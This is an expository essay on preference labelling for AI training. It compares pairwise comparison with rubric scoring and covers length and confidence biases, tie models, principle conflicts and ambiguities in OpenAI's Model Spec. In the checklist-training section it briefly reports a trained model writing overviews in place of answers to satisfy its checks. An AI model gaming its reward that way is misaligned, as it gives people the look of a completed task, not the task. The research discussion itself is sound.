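Setting r to zero in Thurstone's law assumes that the impression one item makes does not influence the impression the other makes. Christopher Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, found a case where a second item reversed people's preference. He asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

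| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When people see both dictionaries, they can easily judge the number of entries, and it matters more than the cover.

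This is awkward for preference labelling because annotators usually see two answers and users usually see one. Letter B gives the date the boiler broke, so Letter A's omission is obvious when the two are side by side. A tenant who received only Letter A might not notice it. The comparison helps here, since the date matters whether or not the tenant notices that it is missing. But the page-long Letter B, which looks thorough alone, might look bloated beside Letter A's four polite sentences, and an annotator might mark it down for a length that would not have bothered the tenant.

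Hsee studied prices for dictionaries, so his figures don't show how often choices between model answers would reverse. But his result means that a direct comparison measures which answer people prefer when they can see both. The preferred answer may not be the one that would satisfy more people if each person saw only one, so a developer has to decide which of the two the labels should identify.

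An annotator's earlier comparisons can also influence later ones. Bramley notes that the method treats every comparison as independent, although judges are likely to remember a script they have already read.

### A true tie, or two different kinds of good

An option such as Meta's "negligibly better / unsure" mixes answers that are about equally good with answers that are good in different ways. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) separates these cases with the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. Someone may find a cup of coffee neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. If the two were equally good, a slightly better cup of tea would beat the coffee. But the person may still have no preference between the improved tea and the coffee, which suggests that the original cups weren't equally good. Chang calls such things "on a par", while other philosophers call them incomparable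 or say that "better" is too vague to settle the matter.

Developers can use this argument to test whether a tie is real. They take a pair that annotators call a tie, make a small change that clearly improves one answer, and ask again. For example, they could add the date the boiler broke to Letter A. If annotators now prefer Letter A, the tie was probably real. If annotators still can't choose, the letters probably differ in kind, for instance because one is safe and the other forceful.

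The test can mislead if the improvement is too small to notice, so the developer should first check that the new Letter A reliably beats the old one. Suppose it does so 75% of the time, and the old Letter A and Letter B split the labels evenly. On a single scale, the new letter should also beat Letter B 75% of the time. A result that stays near 50% over many labels contradicts the single scale, just as the 50% between A and C did. It shows that the pair isn't an ordinary tie, but it doesn't prove that Chang is right about parity, because annotators may be unsure how to weigh the claim about rent.

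The usual statistical treatment of ties can't record this distinction. Roger Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, added a third outcome to the formula:

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

Here π_A is exp(r_A), where r_A is answer A's score, π_B is the same for answer B, and ν (nu) sets how readily annotators call ties. The probability that A wins is π_A divided by the same denominator. When ν is 0, ties never happen and the model reduces to the original formula. When ν is 1, answers with equal scores tie a third of the time, and answers whose scores differ by 2 tie about 24% of the time.

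Using Davidson's model is better than discarding ties, but the model always treats a tie as evidence that two scores are close. If annotators call the landlord letters a tie because one is safer and the other more forceful, the model will move the letters' scores closer together, as though the two were nearly interchangeable.

Annotators may also differ in how close two answers must be before they call a tie. Bramley describes this problem in exam comparisons, where a broad enough middle category almost guarantees that researchers will find no difference between exam boards. The studies he reviews therefore didn't allow ties. Some told judges to toss a coin if they really couldn't separate two scripts, or to note any comparison they were unsure about, which, unlike a coin toss, records the uncertainty in the data.

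### What the winner's label leaves out

A comparison never shows whether either answer is good enough. If both letters told the tenant to stop paying rent, one would still be chosen as better. The subtraction that removes an annotator's strictness also removes any sign that both answers were unacceptable. Bramley makes a related criticism of exam studies, which found differences between boards on the comparison scale but had no way to convert them into marks, so nobody could say whether the differences were large enough to matter. A developer who needs a minimum standard has to check it separately, for example by asking whether the tenant could safely send each letter.

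A comparison also doesn't show why one answer won. Thurstone (1929) insists in *The Measurement of Psychological Value* that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, and that counting a table's legs doesn't describe it completely. A preference label reduces accuracy, tone, length and everything else to a single verdict. *JudgmentBench* notes that developers have difficulty breaking a ranking built from many such verdicts into criteria they could reuse or check. One annotator may choose Letter A because Letter B could get the tenant evicted, and another because Letter A is shorter. Their labels are identical, but the first reason would support a new rule about legal claims and the second a rule about length.

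## Direct comparison and rubric scoring tested side by side

To test whether direct comparison or rubric scoring gives better labels, researchers must already know which answers are better, and they can't use either method to find out. In the latest version of *JudgmentBench*, researchers from Stanford, Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality. They then checked how well lawyers using each method could put the levels back in order.

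### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty legal tasks

Harvey supplied 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had written a rubric of two to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics award points for what a good document should contain and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. The researchers asked it for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They kept the gaps between levels narrow so that comparing the documents wouldn't be trivially easy. In a test, GPT-5.4 picked the excellent document over the good one 69 times out of 100.

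The 51 practising lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between the two methods from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. For rubric scoring, a lawyer scored one document from each level. For direct comparison, the lawyer chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
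| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Random guessing would give about 0 on the first measure and 50% on the second, so with the rubrics the lawyers did only slightly better than chance.

### Why the two measures differ so much

Direct comparison looks six times as good in the first row, but leads by about 13 percentage points in the second. The second row counts each judgement separately, while the first ranks the three levels after pooling all the judgements on a task. To pool them, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to combine the direct comparisons, about 17 for each pair of levels, and averaged the rubric scores at each level.

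A majority vote can be fairly reliable even when each lawyer is only modestly accurate. If each of 17 lawyers has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better document, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each has a 54.2% chance. The actual results were similar. Pooled comparisons ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones on 97% of tasks, while average rubric scores did so on 57%.

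Without ties, a rank correlation over three levels can also only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 for any one task, and swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The mean of 0.908 is so high because most tasks came out in exactly the intended order.

A developer who ranks a few models using many annotators can expect something like the pooled result. For one who collects a single label per pair, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did, the 66.9% figure is more relevant, and it means that a third of the labels contradict the intended order. Hiring more lawyers might not improve the rubric results. Averaging removes random differences between lawyers, but if the criteria measure something other than what the researchers varied, the average will still give the wrong order.

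### Length as a rival explanation

Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they weren't simply choosing the longer document, but length could still have influenced them.

To test this, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent document 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterwards.

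The researchers then assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives an L of 0.133 and a Q of 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With only 12 lawyers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

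The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were equally long. That isn't far above the 54.2% for rubric scoring, although the figures cover different mixes of pairs and the researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores for length.

A preference for longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one misses, and the rewriting may have added useful analysis as well as length.

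Length also complicates the results for model judges. All eight models tested matched the intended order more often by comparing than by scoring. But GPT-5.4-mini did better at comparing than the larger GPT-5.4 (70.2% against 59.9%), and its choices were much easier to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings. When better documents are almost always longer, a judge can often match the intended order just by favouring length.

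### Whether the rubrics suited the test

The criteria usually didn't separate the excellent documents from the intermediate ones. Both earned the same points in 75.4% of criterion-by-criterion comparisons, while the excellent document earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. A rubric for the landlord letters would have the same problem if most of its points were for things both letters do, such as asking for the repair.

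The researchers checked 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. An item that only checks whether a memo mentions a clause may give a passing reference the same point as a careful analysis. Different rubrics might therefore have done better. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results but greatly improved GPT-5.4's, because in its scoring the better documents had earned more points but also lost more to penalties.

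The intended order may not be entirely right either. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience matched it in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with at least 20 years did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that the most experienced lawyers valued something other than the six qualities.

For rubric gaps, the main limitation is that the researchers raised or lowered all six qualities together. The better document was supposed to be better in every respect, so the test wasn't designed to include conflicts like the one between the two landlord letters. In a follow-up, they gave documents mixed strengths and weaknesses and had GPT-5.4 judge them. It matched the intended order 58% of the time when comparing documents directly and 45% when scoring them, but no lawyers judged these mixed pairs.

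### Separating the second answer from the criteria

An annotator who moves from rubric scoring to direct comparison sees a second answer and also stops scoring against criteria. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested these two changes separately in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*.

Professional translators evaluated news translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error by type and severity, which determined the score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw both translations and only chose the better one or called them about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways.

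| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

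The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two annotators. Choosing without marking errors saved a lot of time and barely changed agreement. Agreement was highest when translators saw both translations and marked the errors. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the reasons for a verdict explicit, while someone who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their head. They also acknowledge that the gains in agreement weren't statistically significant, and that the single-translation judgements were collected a year before the others.

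Seeing both translations had a much larger effect on consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it consistently about 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. An annotator who marks a shared error in only one answer scores that answer too low relative to the other. This could happen with the landlord letters if someone deducted a point from Letter A for leaving out the tenant's address but forgot to check whether Letter B left it out too. Inconsistent marking probably also explains why translators who worked on one translation at a time produced so few ties.

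These differences mattered less for ranking whole translation systems. All three methods produced the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems compared.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with the same criteria. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on each criterion and also compared pairs from the same set. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average correlation between two experts' rankings of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

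The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which gave the comparisons an advantage. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with others about 24 times. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgements was equal. Because comparisons lack the absolute standard that ratings supply, the researchers used comparisons to rank the paintings, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place that ranking on the five-point scale.

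### How many comparisons a reliable order needs

Even when each comparison is quick, a reliable ranking can take many of them. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analysed 49 assessments in which judges had compared pieces of work in pairs. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far the final scores reflect stable differences between pieces rather than noise. Reaching 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37.

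Each comparison covers two essays, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90. At the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, reaching 0.70 would take about 10 to 13 minutes per document, two to three times as long as scoring it once with a rubric. This is only a rough illustration, because legal documents may need a different number of comparisons and a single rubric score may not reach 0.70 either.

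The number also depends on who is judging. Experts and peers were more likely than novices to reach a point where further comparisons added little. Reliability figures can also differ because researchers commonly use two different methods to estimate reliability, according to *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, another meta-analysis.

The figures from Verhavert and colleagues are more useful for ranking a fixed set of answers reliably than for training a reward model on a few labels per prompt.

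### Confident wording and forced distinctions

Comparison can also draw attention to differences that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked model judges to choose between two answers, then had another model rewrite the rejected one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual claims. Judges comparing the answers switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the ranking flipped only about 9% of the time.

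Another test used pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. Judges who scored each answer separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges who compared the answers directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though their instructions allowed ties and told them to consider only the formatting. In a further test, one answer broke some of the formatting instructions. Making that answer more assertive led judges to choose it much more often in direct comparison, while separate scoring remained accurate.

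In contrast, Song and colleagues' translators called more ties when they saw both translations. Their annotators were people, and the two studies calculated scores differently. A single score out of seven hides small differences, real or imagined, but a total built from many marked errors can create them. Some of the resistance to confident wording that Tripathi and colleagues found may therefore come from the coarse scale, and an itemised rubric might not show the same resistance.

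The judges were four open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, which are weak by 2026 standards. The finding isn't direct evidence about human annotators, but it is a reason to check what the annotators are responding to. Letter B's claim about rent is the kind of confident statement that could win a comparison without being correct.

### Rubrics and checklists as training signals

The strongest results for rubrics come from training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of thousands of medical and science questions, based on a reference answer. A second model judged the answers of the model in training. In one version, it checked each criterion separately and combined the results:

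score = Σ(w_j × c_j) / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed mistake was worth 0.9.

Suppose a rubric for the landlord letters treats asking for the repair as essential, giving the date as important and being polite as optional, and lists doubtful legal claims as a mistake to avoid. If both letters are polite, Letter A scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76, and Letter B scores 2.0, or 0.69. If the developer makes the date essential, the total rises to 3.2 and Letter B wins by 0.72 to 0.69. Rubric scoring always produces a number, but here the number depends on how the developer weighted the conflicting criteria.

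Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall mark, instead of adding up points. They found that fixed weights could be brittle, which fits Sadler's objection to adding up scores on separate criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model trained on overall marks given with a rubric scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on overall marks given without one.

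Neither model learned from people's comparisons, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with preference labels. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics written by doctors, which may favour a model trained on rubrics. The reference answers account for part of the improvement. In a separate test, training on plain marks gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer raised it to 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with one gave 35.9%.

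In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the two kinds of signal against each other. They had a model write yes-or-no questions for each instruction, such as whether the text contains three commas. A judge scored two answers on every question, helped by a program when one could check the requirement exactly. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one in the training data. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs chosen by two existing reward models.

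Checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all five tests. On IFEval, which checks formatting instructions, they raised the average from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to 76.0. On InFoBench, which tests how well a model meets detailed requirements, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklists, and to 82.0 and 83.5 with the reward models. But the paper's title is too sweeping, because one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers to everyday requests beat another model's.

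When the researchers used the same judge without a checklist, the InFoBench score fell to 76.1. This is good evidence that the specific questions helped, not just the stronger model answering them. But the checklists still had gaps. In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. An annotator comparing whole answers would probably have rejected such an overview without a rule.

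A cleaner test would collect comparisons and rubric scores from the same annotators on the same tasks, then train a separate reward model on each. The *JudgmentBench* data would allow this, but its researchers didn't train any models. Developers can also use different signals for different tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used automatic checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone.

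### Choosing a method for the job

Direct comparison is the better choice when a developer wants to know which answers are better overall and annotators can recognise quality more easily than they can list what makes an answer good, as in legal analysis and painting. The developer should check whether longer or more confident answers win unusually often, ideally by repeating some comparisons with the lengths reversed. If the verdict on each pair matters, each pair needs more than one label.

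Rubric scoring makes more sense for requirements that someone can state in advance and check, such as a word limit, a safe dose or a required contract clause. It also suits deciding whether an answer is good enough to use, and cases where the developer has to explain a score. Writing criteria for each prompt is worth the extra effort, since Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for every question worked less well.

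Where time allows, annotators can see both answers, mark the faults in each and then choose. Song and colleagues' side-by-side error marking took only about 20% longer than marking translations one at a time, and it recorded the faults behind each score. For the landlord letters, an annotator would have to mark both the missing date and the doubtful claim about rent before choosing. The developer could then see that the choice depended on how much each fault matters, which the rubric may not specify.

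## Pairs that the rubric does not settle

An annotator comparing the two landlord letters notes that Letter A gives no date and Letter B makes a doubtful claim about rent. The rubric determines whether these faults settle the choice. It might mention neither fault, only the missing date, or both without ranking them.

Buyl and colleagues sort pairs by how far the criteria decide between the two answers. They used a language model to apply 21 principles to two published datasets of human choices, and the principles did not settle 49% of the pairs in one dataset and 61% in the other. Those figures depend heavily on the choice of principles and model.

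### Criteria as votes

Buyl and colleagues treat each criterion as a vote of +1, −1 or 0, and illustrate the possible results with three criteria: be helpful, avoid harm, and refer to experts.

Suppose a user asks whom to call in an emergency in the US. One answer is "911", and the other is to call the emergency telephone number, which doesn't help a user who doesn't know that number. At least one criterion favours "911" and none favours the other answer, so the pair is a consensus and needs no further judgement from the annotator.

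When the two answers to a question about a headache are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor", the criteria conflict, so the annotator has to decide whether being helpful or referring people to experts matters more.

The last question is how to stay healthy, and the answers are "Eat a balanced meal" and "Exercise regularly". No criterion favours either answer, so the rubric does not settle the pair. A doctor who knew the person might strongly prefer one, but the three criteria could neither justify nor rule out that preference.

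These votes don't record how strongly a criterion favours an answer, so a slight advantage for one answer counts as much as an overwhelming advantage for the other. OpenAI's rule for the InstructGPT evaluations can't be applied without that information, because it lets a much more helpful answer beat one that is only slightly more truthful. A consensus can also rest on a single vote. With 21 criteria, one +1 and twenty zeros count as a consensus, just as 21 votes for the same answer do.

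### Why more criteria don't close every gap

Suppose a rubric's only two criteria for the landlord letters are that the letter asks for the repair and that it is polite. Both letters meet both criteria, so the pair is a silence. The developer adds a criterion for saying when the boiler broke, and Letter B wins by consensus. The developer then adds a criterion against doubtful legal claims, which favours Letter A, so the pair becomes a conflict.

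Narrowing a criterion has the opposite effect. If the developer rewrites the last criterion to forbid only advice to break the law, Letter B passes because it presents withholding rent as lawful, and the conflict disappears. But the rubric then has no criterion for choosing between two letters that differ only in a doubtful legal claim, a choice the broad version settled.

To estimate roughly how strong the effect can be, suppose that each criterion favours A in 10% of pairs, B in 10% and neither in 80%, and that the votes are independent. With k criteria, the chance of a silence is 0.8^k, and the chance of a consensus is 2 × (0.9^k − 0.8^k). The rest are conflicts.

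| Number of criteria | Silence | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 10 | 11% | 48% | 41% |
| 21 | 1% | 20% | 79% |

Under these assumptions, consensus peaks at about 54% with six criteria. After that, each new criterion creates more conflicts than it eliminates cases in which no criterion favours either answer. Real criteria aren't independent, though. A racist answer will usually lose on both equality and human rights, so the criteria tend to favour the same answer and conflicts build up more slowly. The assumptions therefore exaggerate the speed of the change, but its direction is the one Buyl and colleagues expect.

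They note that a developer can also change the pairs instead of the rubric. Making the two answers more distinct leaves fewer pairs that the criteria fail to separate, but it probably also adds pairs on which the criteria conflict.

### What 21 principles settle in real data

The first dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the preference data that Anthropic collected by largely trusting annotators' intuitions. Buyl and colleagues used its 2,354 test pairs. The second was PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons from the research group PKU-Alignment, with 16,422 test pairs.

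Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers borrowed 21 short statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathers principles for chatbots from the public. Some are broad, such as being as helpful as possible, and others concern racism, conspiracy theories or democracy. Two are almost opposites, since one puts the common good above individual preferences and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

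GPT-4o voted on every pair under every principle, choosing the answer that followed the principle better, or neither if the principle was irrelevant or the difference was unclear. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and discarded the few cases where the order affected its vote.

| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Silence | 33.0% | 47.4% |

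Silences were two to three and a half times as common here as conflicts, although discussions of rubrics often focus on conflicts, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. Each of the 21 principles was neutral on more than half of the pairs in both datasets. This may be due as much to the list of principles as to the data, because few conversations involve democracy or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o also had instructions to abstain unless one answer was clearly better, and a less strict judge would have found fewer silences.

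Even when the rubric does not settle a pair, the data records a winner. The label looks exactly like one from a consensus pair, and a reward model learns from both in the same way.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show how often a forced choice can hide indecision, although they studied 24 language models rather than human annotators. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, from a list of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they chose one of those between 48% and 100% of the time. The forced answers apparently included a lot of noise. For one large Llama model, excluding the undecided answers raised the correlation between its ranking of values and its choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

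It is useful to keep "equal preference" and "depends" separate because they correspond roughly to silence and conflict. But when Mahajan and colleagues also offered these options in the dilemmas, some models avoided nearly every choice, leaving too few decisions for a meaningful ranking. Annotators might also overuse the options to avoid hard choices.

### Are choices against a consensus arbitrary?

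In consensus pairs, where the principles agree on which answer is better, annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this rate "discretion arbitrariness", reasoning that annotators have nothing left to decide when the principles agree.

"Arbitrary" suggests that the annotators had no good reason for their choices, which the measurement can't show. They had never seen the 21 principles. When the landlord rubric had three criteria and no mention of legal claims, Letter B won by consensus. An annotator who chose Letter A because Letter B might get the tenant evicted would have counted as arbitrary, even though they had found the criterion that the rubric lacked.

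In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators made an overall choice and also recorded separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. For helpfulness, they were to consider only quality, clarity and relevance. Their helpfulness choices went against the consensus in 20.0% of cases. Since many of the 21 principles concern harm, some of the annotators who disagreed with the consensus were probably just following their instructions.

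The votes may also be wrong. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks whether people are still trying to convict Trump for inciting a riot. One answer asks the user to be more specific, and the other asserts that the Justice Department is suing the President. GPT-4o judged that the request for a clearer question did better on rejecting conspiracy theories, which is at best debatable. When GPT-4o judged whole answers, it contradicted its own consensus in less than 1% of cases in either dataset, as one would expect. Other models contradicted that consensus more often, with rates on HH-RLHF of 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Part of what looks like human arbitrariness may therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o.

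Some of the annotators' departures from the consensus are probably inconsistency. Two reward models that the researchers trained on the HH-RLHF labels went against the consensus in 21.8% and 22.9% of cases, compared with 28.9% for the annotators. Training tends to average out one-off mistakes and keep recurring patterns. The drop is therefore weak evidence that roughly a quarter of the annotators' departures were one-off and the rest followed some pattern, such as a criterion that annotators share but the list omits. The evidence is weak because the reward models matched only 75% of the test labels and must have added errors of their own.

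A rate of 28.9% is also less alarming given that Anthropic's annotators and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time on this data. They differed from each other more often than the annotators differed from the principles.

Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's perspective may have shaped the results, and that even a single principle such as rejecting cruelty can require judgement. To check the votes directly, other people could look at the consensus pairs that annotators decided the other way, with the labels hidden, and judge which answer follows each principle better. If these people confirmed GPT-4o's votes, the developer could investigate whether the annotators had been careless or had applied a criterion of their own.

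### Which principle wins a conflict

Although a single label doesn't include a reason, a developer with enough labels on conflict pairs can estimate how annotators weigh the criteria.

In an HH-RLHF conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. One answer asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. The other offers to help fix it. GPT-4o judged the question better on avoiding professional advice and on the common good, and the offer better on being helpful and non-threatening. The annotator preferred the question. Buyl and colleagues count this as four wins, because each of the two principles favouring the question beat each of the two favouring the offer.

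They then calculate how often annotators side with each principle when it conflicts with another. If avoiding harm and being helpful conflict in 100 pairs, and annotators side with avoiding harm in 80, avoiding harm has what they call a supremacy of 0.8 over being helpful. Finally, they apply the Bradley-Terry formula to principles instead of answers, giving each principle a single weight so that the weights reproduce these proportions as closely as possible. A supremacy of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 between the two weights. Principles that frequently conflict have more influence on the fit.

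In HH-RLHF, the principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom. This order makes sense for data about harmlessness, and it could be very different in the helpfulness half of the dataset. No principle took priority in all its conflicts, so the annotators weren't following a strict ranking of this list.

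The method credits a principle whenever it favours the winning answer, even if the annotator chose that answer for another reason. In the résumé case, the annotator may have objected to helping someone lie to an employer, which no principle on the list mentions, but avoiding professional advice was still credited with two wins. The weights also pool many people's choices, so they don't show how much annotators differ. A supremacy of 0.8 could mean that everyone sides with avoiding harm four times out of five, or that four in five annotators always do and the rest never do, and a developer would respond differently to each.

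Buyl and colleagues used the weights to test whether trained models settle conflicts as annotators do. They compared rankings of the principles by the share of principle pairs that appeared in opposite order, so 0% means identical rankings and 100% means reversed ones. On HH-RLHF, the two reward models they trained differed from the annotators by 14% and 21%. A Llama and a Mistral chat model differed by 69% and 39% before they were trained with those reward models, and by 71% and 44% afterwards.

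So the reward models learned much of how annotators settle conflicts, but the chat models apparently didn't. These were small models, and the researchers measured their preferences by asking them which of two answers was better. Training may have changed what the models write without changing how they answer that question.

### Ambiguity inside a single criterion

The votes only make sense if each criterion has a definite verdict, and even long, careful rules can fail to give one. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document, describes in detail how the company's models should behave and includes examples of good and bad answers. Developers use such documents to produce training signals, often by having a language model judge whether an answer complies.

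One statement in the Spec requires the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, and also to include a disclaimer and give generic advice that doesn't detail what it is for. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, had language models judge answers against this statement, and the judges failed answers that gave CPR instructions. The researchers thought that performing CPR was an obvious way to prevent imminent harm, and that the judges had followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

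The text supports both readings, since its opening favours the CPR instructions and its later restrictions count against them. The conflict is therefore within one criterion, and a single vote of +1 or −1 would conceal it. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues found the Spec's statement on refusals straightforward to evaluate. It normally calls for a brief apology and a brief statement that the assistant can't help.

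### Stress-testing the Model Spec

*SpecEval* mostly tests one statement at a time. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for requests that set one value against another. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair that forces the answer to trade one value off against the other. They also produced versions in which the user strongly favours one of the two values. In one, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs.

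This gave them more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and scored every model's answer on both scales. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more. If OpenAI's five models score 6, 6, 5, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is above 2, and the threshold for high disagreement is 1.5. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

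Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's own rules. Each judge read the whole Spec, the request and the answer, and decided whether the answer complied. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
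| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues divided the scenarios more finely by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% in the group with the least disagreement to 9.7% in the group with the most.

The scenarios revealed several kinds of fault, including conflicts between rules. For example, the Spec requires the assistant to assume the user's best intentions and also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm, refusing could break the first rule and helping could break the second.

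Others were ambiguities. In a scenario about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges failed both for not taking an objective point of view, but the Spec does not make clear what an objective view of fair pricing would be.

Some rules also lacked detail. In one case, a user in a dangerous situation wants to build a weapon from household items for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to help with the weapon, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. In a direct comparison, most annotators would probably prefer a refusal with useful alternatives, but every answer passed the pass-or-fail check, so the rubric does not settle the pair. The statement on refusals might not help either, since it usually favours brevity but makes an exception for risky situations.

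The judges often disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1%, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. On average, pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time. Judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. That is close to the figures for people comparing summaries and chatbot answers, although these judges were checking answers for compliance rather than choosing between two.

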